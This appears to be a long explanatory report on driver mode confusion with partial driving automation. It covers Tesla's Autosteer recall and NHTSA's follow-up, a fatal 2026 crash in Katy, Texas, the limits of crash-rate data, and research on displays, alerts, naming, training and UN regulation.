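NHTSA found that the other Level 2 systems it tested suspended lane centering when drivers steered and then resumed it automatically, as the Honda and the Toyota do. A careless nudge of the wheel in one of those cars would have interrupted lane centering only briefly, so it is plausible that Tesla's design turned some small mistakes into crashes. However, NHTSA published no comparable crash count for the other carmakers. Most of them learn of a crash only when a customer files a claim, so a low count would be weak evidence that their cars had fewer of these crashes.

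### The recall and the 20 crashes after it

On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars, covering every version of Autosteer built up to that month, to update their software. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes a higher risk of collision if drivers are unprepared to intervene, do not recognize that Autosteer is canceled or not engaged, or do not recognize that they are using it where it works poorly. The public summary, reproduced in Justia's *Tesla Model S 2022* (2023), also refers to a driver who "fails to recognize when Autosteer is canceled or not engaged." This could describe a driver who cancels Autosteer by nudging the wheel, or one whose lever pull fails to register.

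In its recall report, Tesla wrote that it was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis." Four months later, NHTSA wrote that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion" in that report. The two statements are compatible because Tesla conceded that Autosteer's controls may not be enough to prevent misuse, but not that NHTSA had correctly explained the crashes it reviewed. Tesla did not say in the report which parts of the analysis it disputed. It therefore acknowledged that drivers can miss a cancellation, but did not admit that the drivers in the 111 crashes had missed one.

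Tesla's report uses the word "misuse" both for a driver who sincerely thinks that Autosteer is still holding the lane after a cancellation and for one who fails to stay ready to intervene, which makes the two cases hard to tell apart. Tesla also listed nine warranty claims that might be related to the defect. That number is very weak evidence of how common confusion was, because a driver who never noticed that Autosteer was off would have no reason to bring the car in for repair.

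NHTSA closed EA22-002 on April 25, 2024, and on the same day opened a recall query, numbered RQ24009, to check whether the update had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) names mode confusion as one of the problems to examine and cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In a letter to Tesla the following month, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the agency sorted them into the same three types:

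| Crash type | Before the recall | Cars with the update |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Lost grip | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver's steering canceled Autosteer | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The proportions of the three crash types barely changed after the update. If the update had worked especially well against unnoticed cancellation, that type's share should have fallen. But five crashes out of 20 are compatible with a true share anywhere between about 9% and 49%, and the shares would also stay the same if the update had reduced all three types by the same percentage.

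Monthly crash counts look more favorable but are no more reliable. NHTSA attributed 56 crashes to canceled steering in roughly the year to August 2023, or four to five a month. The five crashes in the four and a half months after the recall work out to about one a month. However, the update reached cars gradually, crash reports can arrive late, and NHTSA called its count preliminary.

In its letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven each week with and without Autopilot, split by whether the car had the update, which would allow a proper before-and-after comparison. It also asked how many owners had turned on the part of the update aimed at mode confusion, an optional setting that makes a steering override end cruise control too. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 cars by the end of 2025, almost 99% of the total. A car counts as remedied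 whether or not its owner has turned on that setting.

NHTSA does not appear to have closed the query. If so, the agency has yet to decide whether the recall dealt with the problem.

### A house in Katy, Texas

On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told first responders that the car was on "autopilot," according to KPRC's *Driver charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Katy-area home* (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal accident investigator, released its first findings in July. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

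Tesla describes Autopilot as steering, accelerating and braking within a lane, while Full Self-Driving, also a Level 2 system, responds to traffic signals and changes lanes as well (Shepardson, 2026, *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*). In the Katy crash, Full Self-Driving had switched on the turn signal by itself shortly before the driver floored the accelerator. A driver supervising it has to judge whether it will make the next turn as well as whether it is steering, so the crash provides only limited evidence about lane centering.

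The driver's statement and the car's data may conflict less than they seem to, because overriding the system does not necessarily switch all of it off. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) contrasts the driver's claim that the system was on with the finding that he had overridden it. Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* describes a lawsuit over an earlier fatal crash, in which the evidence showed that pressing the accelerator overrode Autopilot's speed control but left Autosteer working. Its writer was not certain that Full Self-Driving behaves the same way. The NTSB's preliminary report does not state whether the car was still steering itself in the last seconds.

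The driver may have been confused about what he had overridden. According to the charging document described in Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash*, he had pressed the accelerator at a stop sign moments earlier to hurry the car through. Electrek reports that drivers often do this because the car keeps steering while they control its speed. Someone used to that might expect the car to still make its turn. This would explain a brief push on the pedal, but would hardly explain holding it to the floor for about six seconds.

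Electrek argues that the driver, whose foot was already resting on the accelerator, panicked and pressed it instead of the brake. This fits investigators' findings, reported by KPRC, that pressure on the accelerator rose steadily to 100% and that the driver never braked in the final minute. It also fits a Tesla executive's statement, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the accelerator was still down after the crash. Drivers who think they are braking tend to press harder when the car doesn't slow. A driver can make this mistake with no false belief about the automation, although this driver's habit of pressing the accelerator to speed the car up may be why his foot was on that pedal.

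His statement could also be an excuse, since a driver who has just killed someone has a strong motive to blame the car. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on July 1. They point to searches on his phone in the weeks before the crash, including "Tesla fsd too timid," as signs that he overrode the speed on purpose. The searches might explain why he would speed the car up at a stop sign, but not why he would deliberately accelerate toward a house.

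His memory may be unreliable. He recalled changing the music and looking at the navigation screen, and told paramedics that he then passed out. Doctors found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and tests for alcohol and common street drugs were negative. If he did lose consciousness, he may have said "autopilot" to describe the car as he last remembered it, not its final seconds.

The NTSB has not determined a probable cause in its preliminary report. Its finding supports Tesla's statement about the pedal, as Shepardson notes, but does not explain why the driver pressed it. The courts may not explain that either, because their role is to assign responsibility. In the earlier case, a Florida jury put 67% of the blame on the driver and 33% on Tesla, according to Electrek.

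### The log and the belief

To establish that mode confusion caused a crash, an investigator needs to know which mode the car was in, which mode the driver thought it was in, and that the driver acted on that belief. Modern cars record the mode fairly well, but investigators can usually ask drivers what they believed only after the crash. By then the driver may be dead, injured, facing charges, or honestly reconstructing events from what happened next.

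Investigators can seldom tell from cabin video whether a driver was confused or reckless, because the two look alike. Even a driver who looks attentive may not be. In Fortune (2024), the engineering researcher Missy Cummings says that with your eyes on the road, "you can be a million miles away in your head."

Investigators also use the log to choose which crashes to examine. For the recall query, NHTSA defined a relevant crash as one in which the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash began. This rule includes a driver who crashes four seconds after nudging the wheel, but not one who switched Autosteer off a minute earlier, forgot, and let the car wander on a straight road. The driver in Momen and colleagues' Model X apparently forgot in the same way.

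The time window also affects crash rates. A hypothetical fleet drives 10 million miles with lane centering on and 10 million with it off. It has 10 crashes with the system on, 20 in ordinary manual driving, and 2 just after the system cancelled without the driver noticing.

| How the 2 crashes are counted | Crashes per million miles, system on | Crashes per million miles, manual | Apparent benefit |
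|---|---|---|---|
| By the mode at impact | 1.0 | 2.2 | 55% |
| As system crashes, because it was on within 30 seconds | 1.2 | 2.0 | 40% |

If analysts classify crashes by the mode the car was in at impact, they count every crash caused by an unnoticed cancellation as a manual-driving crash, which makes manual driving look more dangerous compared with the automation.

### What a crash rate needs

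Calculating a crash rate for Autopilot requires a complete count of crashes and the distance driven in the same conditions, and NHTSA had neither. NHTSA found that Tesla is not aware of every crash, even severe ones, because a car can report a crash only if it has a cellular connection and an undamaged antenna. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deployed in only 18% of crashes that US police reported in 2021. Tesla's published crash rates usually give the miles driven per deployment of such a device, so they leave out most minor crashes. Crashes from canceled steering may be especially likely to go uncounted, because the known ones seldom hurt anyone.

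Crash counts for Full Self-Driving also have gaps. In March 2026 NHTSA began a deeper investigation into whether the system warns drivers in time when glare or dust impairs its cameras. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labeling kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has also investigated delays in Tesla's crash reports, according to CBT News' *NHTSA probes Tesla over delayed crash reports tied to driver-assistance systems*.

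Researchers don't need to know which mode a car was in if they compare all crashes of cars that have a function with all crashes of similar cars that don't. This works well for lane departure prevention, which IIHS found most drivers leave on, but poorly for partial automation, which can be on for only a small share of miles. The Cadillacs in LeBlanc and colleagues' records had Super Cruise engaged for 7% of their miles. Even if it halved the risk of a crash whenever it was on, the cars' total crashes would fall by only about 3.5%, assuming that crashes are spread evenly over the miles. The real figure would be lower because Super Cruise is used on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads.

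Detecting so small a difference takes a great many crashes. If two groups of cars drive the same distance and each has about *n* crashes, chance alone makes the ratio between them uncertain by roughly

1.96 × √(2 ÷ *n*)

This falls to 3.5% only when *n* reaches about 6,000 in each group. The groups would also have to match in every other respect. Cars with partial automation usually have lane departure prevention and automatic emergency braking too, so a researcher who compared them with older cars lacking all three would credit partial automation with the other two systems' benefits.

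A well-matched comparison of this kind would measure the net effect of partial automation on crashes. Suppose lane centering prevents 50 crashes in which tired drivers would have drifted off the road, and drivers who wrongly think it is on cause 50 others. The two groups of cars would have the same crash rate, so the comparison would not reveal the crashes caused by mode confusion.

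## Displays, controls and training that have been tried

Crash rates are too coarse a measure to show whether a remedy for mode confusion works, so researchers mostly measure effects that come before a crash. They show people a display and ask what the car is doing, or they stop the steering assistance in a simulator and measure how far the car drifts. These tests produce clear evidence of what drivers know but weaker evidence of how they behave.

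### Seeing that the steering has stopped

A few minutes of explanation can help people read a dashboard. In *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2020), 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class and reported after each one what adaptive cruise control and lane centering had been doing. Half saw a simple instrument panel and the other half a complex one. Half of the volunteers also had a short orientation to the icons beforehand.

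According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), most people who did not receive the orientation struggled to tell when lane centering was inactive. Many who received it could tell, though they often couldn't explain why the steering had stopped. The orientation did not help with cruise control. Most volunteers in both groups did not understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the car to detect. The simple panel was no better than the complex one at showing what lane centering was doing.

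The volunteers only had to watch, and they knew a question was coming, so their scores are close to the best drivers could manage with this display. Anyone who missed the change in a quiet room would probably miss it in traffic too.

Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding of driving control*, reviewed 23 instrument panels from 20 car brands and built 45 displays from the common elements. The displays combined three ways of showing the gap to the vehicle ahead, five ways of showing that the car is steering, and three versions of a reminder to hold the wheel (an icon of hands on a wheel with the words "Keep hands on steering wheel," the icon alone, or no reminder). Each of 1,080 people who had used both functions saw one display online and answered questions about who was steering, who was controlling the speed, and whether the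 driver had to hold the wheel.

The steering and speed graphics made no detectable difference. Whichever graphic people saw, around 16% thought the car was doing all the steering, over 18% thought the driver was, and the rest chose some mixture. The reminder about hands raised the share of respondents who knew they had to hold the wheel from 82.5% without it to 87.8% with the icon and about 94% with the icon and text.

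That starting figure is probably too high, because the introduction to the questionnaire had told respondents to keep their hands on the wheel. The null result for the steering graphics is also limited, because both functions were active in all 45 displays. Redrawing the graphic for "on" changed little, but the experiment could not show whether any of the five designs would help a driver notice a switch to standby. Kim and colleagues attribute the scattered answers to the systems themselves, since even a careful driver may find it hard to say who is steering when the driver and the system steer together.

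### Sounds, vibration and advance warning

A display helps only drivers who look at it, so designers have added signals that reach drivers who are watching the road. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested a combination of these signals in a simulator. On sharp bends and where lane lines were missing, lane centering stopped and later resumed by itself while cruise control kept running. In thick fog, both functions stopped.

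One group of drivers had only an ordinary dashboard. The other group also saw a cloud on the panel that turned from yellow to red as the system neared its limits, with a message such as advice to slow down for a bend. Two falling notes signaled that the steering had stopped, and three that both functions had. The steering wheel was stiffer while lane centering was on, and jerked three times when it stopped. Forty people aged 39 to 65 took part in three sessions, a week apart. The researchers measured the average distance between the car and the center of the lane after the assistance stopped:

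| Where assistance stopped | Dashboard only, first session | Dashboard only, last session | All signals, first session | All signals, last session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.43 m | 0.43 m | 0.30 m | 0.29 m |
| Sharp bend | 0.81 m | 0.65 m | 1.12 m | 0.64 m |
| Missing lane lines | 1.36 m | 1.14 m | 1.48 m | 1.01 m |

The extra signals made a statistically significant difference only in fog. On bends and where the lines were missing, both groups improved with practice, and the signals did not speed this up. Because the drivers got all the signals at once, the experiment can't show which signals helped in the fog. Monsaingeon and colleagues suspect that drivers noticed the cloud from the corner of the eye, because they did not look at the panel any more than the other group.

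Drivers who had the signals learned more about whether the system can handle any bend, scoring 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.3 for the others. They did not learn which function had stopped, although the tones were designed to indicate this. When drivers rated the false statement that cruise control also stops in sharp bends, those with all the signals scored 5.1 out of 10 after the last session and those with the plain dashboard scored 6.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Drivers with the extra signals also found driving more demanding, and their trust in the system grew more.

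These drivers had read a tutorial explaining the signals, and something happened on the road every 90 seconds. Drivers in ordinary traffic have neither advantage. At least one of Wilson's drivers missed an accidental disengagement even though the car sounded an alert. An alert has to stand out from the car's other noises, and the driver has to know what it means.

Louder or more frequent alerts could lead drivers to stop using the system. IIHS notes that drivers often find alert sounds annoying, and its dealer checks suggest that they more often switch off systems that rely on sound. A chime linked to the lane lines on the display would also give mostly false alarms, since most of the "not detected" readings in Yang and colleagues' recordings were wrong.

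A chime that sounded only when the system stopped steering would be more informative. It might also be rare enough to tolerate, since AAA's drivers in Los Angeles had a dropout about once every 22 miles in cars that require hands on the wheel. But lane centering that drops into standby in patches of shadow would chime far more often, which may be why Honda made its beep optional. Drivers on roads where the system stops steering most often probably find the beep most irritating, but they also lose the most by silencing it.

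IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) reports that drivers say they want safeguards, based on a survey of more than 1,000 people about lane centering, automated lane changes and driver monitoring. Their answers don't show how many would leave a frequent chime switched on.

### What the controls do

Carmakers can also remove a confusing state instead of signaling it. Tesla's December 2023 recall update did some of each. According to the recall report, it made visual alerts more prominent and simplified turning Autosteer on and off. It also added checks when drivers turn Autosteer on, when they use it away from controlled-access highways, and when the car approaches traffic lights or stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly fail to show that they are paying attention lose access to Autosteer. The changes depended on the car's hardware.

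The change aimed most directly at mode confusion was an optional setting that starts steering and cruise control with a single action and ends both when the driver overrides the steering. Janssen and colleagues distinguished three ways drivers end up with cruise control on and steering off: a failed second pull of the lever, a nudge of the wheel that cancels only the steering, and a deliberate choice. The setting largely removes the first two. Eom and Lee's simulator trials favored this kind of change over extra indicators, although it can slow the car unexpectedly.

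NHTSA was not satisfied with the recall and opened a query into it, citing crashes and its own preliminary tests of updated cars. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Drivers who have never heard of mode confusion have little reason to look for such a setting, and those who do are probably not the ones who need it most.

Ford and Nissan used cooperative steering, in which lane centering stays on while the driver steers within the lane. Mueller and colleagues surveyed 1,260 owners of Ford, Nissan, Tesla and General Motors cars to find out whether they understood how their own car's system behaved. Each owner watched a video of a driver moving from one side of the lane to the other and then chose the response they expected from their own system.

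Most owners of each of the four makes thought the steering help stayed on. Only a small minority in each group thought it ended completely, as it did in the Teslas. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, General Motors' system could resume by itself, but only after the driver had returned to the center of the lane and stopped steering, and sometimes after a delay.

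Those answers weaken the main argument for canceling, which is that it leaves no doubt about who is steering. That is true only for drivers who know that the assistance cancels. A Tesla owner who believes that it stays on after a nudge may relax immediately afterward, and the 111 crashes that NHTSA linked to canceled steering are consistent with drivers holding that belief.

The owners also watched their make of car pass a pickup truck towing a trailer, once when the truck was hugging the lane line and once after it had been swerving. Owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely to say they would have no hands on the wheel in the first case, and 48% less likely in the second. There was no clear difference on an empty freeway. Few owners gave that answer, with about 10% of Tesla and General Motors owners and 5% of Ford and Nissan owners doing so after the swerving.

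These are stated intentions, and the effect of the design can't be separated from the effect of the brand, because Nissan requires hands on the wheel, Ford allows hands-free driving on some roads, and the two attract different buyers. Cooperative steering also doesn't help a driver whose assistance stops because the lane markings have faded.

### Names and descriptions

A system's name can lead drivers to expect too much or too little of it. In a survey that IIHS reported in 2019, more than 2,000 drivers each answered questions about two of five Level 2 systems, knowing only the names. Asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four names, including Super Cruise. Yet Super Cruise was the only one of the five that didn't warn drivers who let go of the wheel. Six percent thought a nap would be safe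 with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

The researchers did not mention Tesla, but many respondents had surely heard of Autopilot in the news, so the survey measured the name's reputation as well as its meaning. The survey also recorded only first impressions, which a manual or a week of driving might correct.

In an experiment funded by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) gave 90 people one of two introductions to the same system, Super Cruise in a Cadillac with its badges covered. Half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials with the same safety information but more emphasis on what the system could do. In both groups, people learned from a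 booklet, a video or a live demonstration. The AutonoDrive video showed the driver smiling with her hands behind her head. Participants then drove about 31 miles of freeway with a researcher beside them.

| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that lane lines must be visible, before driving | 96% | 76% |
| Knew that the system does not respond to vehicles alongside, after driving | 84% | 44% |
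| Hands away from the wheel, first two minutes analyzed | 61% | 81% |
| Hands away from the wheel, all eight minutes analyzed | 77% | 88% |

All but two of the 90 participants knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over. The upbeat version led participants to overestimate the system but didn't change their understanding of their duty. Because Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, the time they spent with their hands off the wheel is a sign of confidence rather than misuse.

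Driving did not correct the inflated beliefs. Before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the DriveAssist group that the car would avoid a collision in all eight situations on the questionnaire. Afterward, the two groups differed clearly in only three, because the DriveAssist group had become more confident. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. They had driven on a quiet freeway, where nothing happened to contradict their beliefs. Sullivan and Flannagan's drivers likewise had no experience that corrected their beliefs about small vehicles.

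Near the end of the route, Super Cruise gave back control with no advance notice, sounding a beep and flashing a red light on the wheel. Fifteen drivers took more than four seconds to take the wheel, and the researcher had to prompt some of them. The name made no significant difference. Drivers who had seen the live demonstration were the least likely to respond within four seconds and had spent the most time with their feet away from the pedals, perhaps because watching a calm expert drive teaches people to relax as well as how to use the controls. Even so, they rated their training as more useful than the video group rated theirs.

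### Lessons that raise scores

Teaching people about the systems reliably improves their test results. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (*Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, 2025) divided 36 middle-aged and older people who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping assistance into three groups of 12. One group read owner's manuals, another read a short illustrated summary on a tablet, and the third used a simulator to practice eight situations the systems can't handle, including fog, faded lines and a sharp curve. Everyone took the same quiz before training, right after it, and again up to a week later, after a drive on the road.

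The researchers' statistical model gives these estimates for middle-aged women who read the manuals (age and gender made no clear difference):

| Quiz questions | Before | Straight after | After the road drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 64% | 92% | 89% |
| Multiple choice | 17% | 66% | 63% |

The gains lasted about a week, although people may have remembered some of the quiz, which they were taking for the third time. The tablet group gained about 18 points more than the manual group on multiple choice straight after the training, but that lead was no longer statistically clear at the final quiz. Simulator practice was no better than reading.

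During the road drive, which lasted a little over half an hour, the tablet group switched on lane keeping 1.4 times as often as the manual group, and cruise control 1.45 times as often. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as safer use. But drivers may press the button more often because they choose suitable moments to use the assistance or because they keep losing it, so the count alone isn't enough to show safer use. An experimenter sat in the car to answer questions. The researchers did not measure whether drivers noticed when the steering stopped.

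Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025) came closer to testing behavior in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance*. In two experiments with 60 people each, they compared training content and methods, then had everyone drive a simulator through situations in which the systems would not work reliably. All the training improved knowledge. Question-and-answer feedback helped most in the first experiment, and training inside a real car beat video in the second. But no type of training made drivers significantly better at deciding to switch the system off when it could not handle the situation.

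Everyone in both experiments had some training, so the results compare one lesson with another and can't show whether any lesson is better than none. Still, they agree with Monsaingeon's finding that drivers can learn a system's limits without steering any better when it reaches them. An earlier experiment by Boelhouwer and colleagues, included in Zhang, Kim and Brennan's review, also found that information from owner's manuals did not help drivers decide when to take over.

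Few experiments have followed drivers beyond a few weeks. Singer and Jenness describe one by Beggiato and colleagues, in which 15 people learned about adaptive cruise control and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Limits they had learned about but never encountered on the road tended to disappear from their mental models. Drivers may therefore be quickest to forget what they were taught about rare failures, and a steering dropout that they don't notice cannot remind them.

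Most drivers never get formal training. *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025) examined which kinds of training drivers would use voluntarily. Participants drove a Ford Mustang Mach-E, which they were told was a prototype, along a 107-mile route. Everyone had a flip-book on the passenger seat. Half could also watch a video while parked, and the other half could play short interactive messages at set points along the road. More than 80% of those offered the messages completed most or all of them, and participants were significantly more likely to report using the messages than the video or the flip-book.

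The researchers did not test whether anyone learned from the messages. They also chose a quiet road and started each message where the car was going straight with no merging traffic, conditions a carmaker could not easily guarantee. In focus groups before the drive, owners rejected the idea of a live demonstration by dealership staff. Such demonstrations may not help much, given how the demonstration group in the Cadillac responded to the beep.

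### What regulators and testers ask for

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers the approval of Level 2 systems in the European Union and other places that apply UN vehicle rules, but not in the United States. It distinguishes system states more precisely than most dashboards do. In "passive" standby, nothing prevents the system from becoming active, while in "inactive" standby, some condition does. Showing one gray icon for both would recreate the problem that Eom and Lee described in cruise control displays.

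Under the regulation, the system must give drivers enough information to supervise it, and carmakers must aim to prevent foreseeable misuse. According to its introduction, drivers trust a better system more, and may come to confuse it with full automation. The system must check that drivers have their hands on the wheel, their eyes on the road, or both, and bring the car to a stop if they ignore its warnings. Carmakers should also avoid marketing terms that national authorities have judged misleading.

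The most obvious remedy for drivers who change cars is a common standard for displays, messages, modes and ways of overriding the system, which UNECE says has yet to be developed. Carmakers must supply educational materials, but UNECE concedes that approval authorities cannot guarantee that drivers read or understand them.

Euro NCAP, the European consumer testing program, can reward good design but cannot require it. When it began grading highway assistance in 2020, it gave one score for how well the car steered and kept its distance, and another for how well the design kept the driver engaged. The engagement score covered honest marketing, a clear display of system status, driver monitoring, and steering that works together with the driver's own. The weaker score limited the grade, so excellent steering could not make up for a design that left the driver poorly informed. In the first round,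 a Tesla Model 3 scored high for assistance but low for driver engagement, and its grade was only "Moderate". Euro NCAP has since revised the scheme.

UN delegates are widening what Level 2 systems may do. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records the discussions in GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, which sent new amendments to Regulation 171 forward in January 2026 for a vote in June. Norway's delegate welcomed the stricter driver monitoring but feared that more hands-off driving and more maneuvers started by the system would bring assistance too close to automated driving. One of Wilson's drivers could tell that the car had stopped steering because they were holding the wheel, a cue that hands-off driving removes.

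China's delegate asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier version was safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to fix safety faults. The chair of the working party said it would welcome safety data from any delegation.
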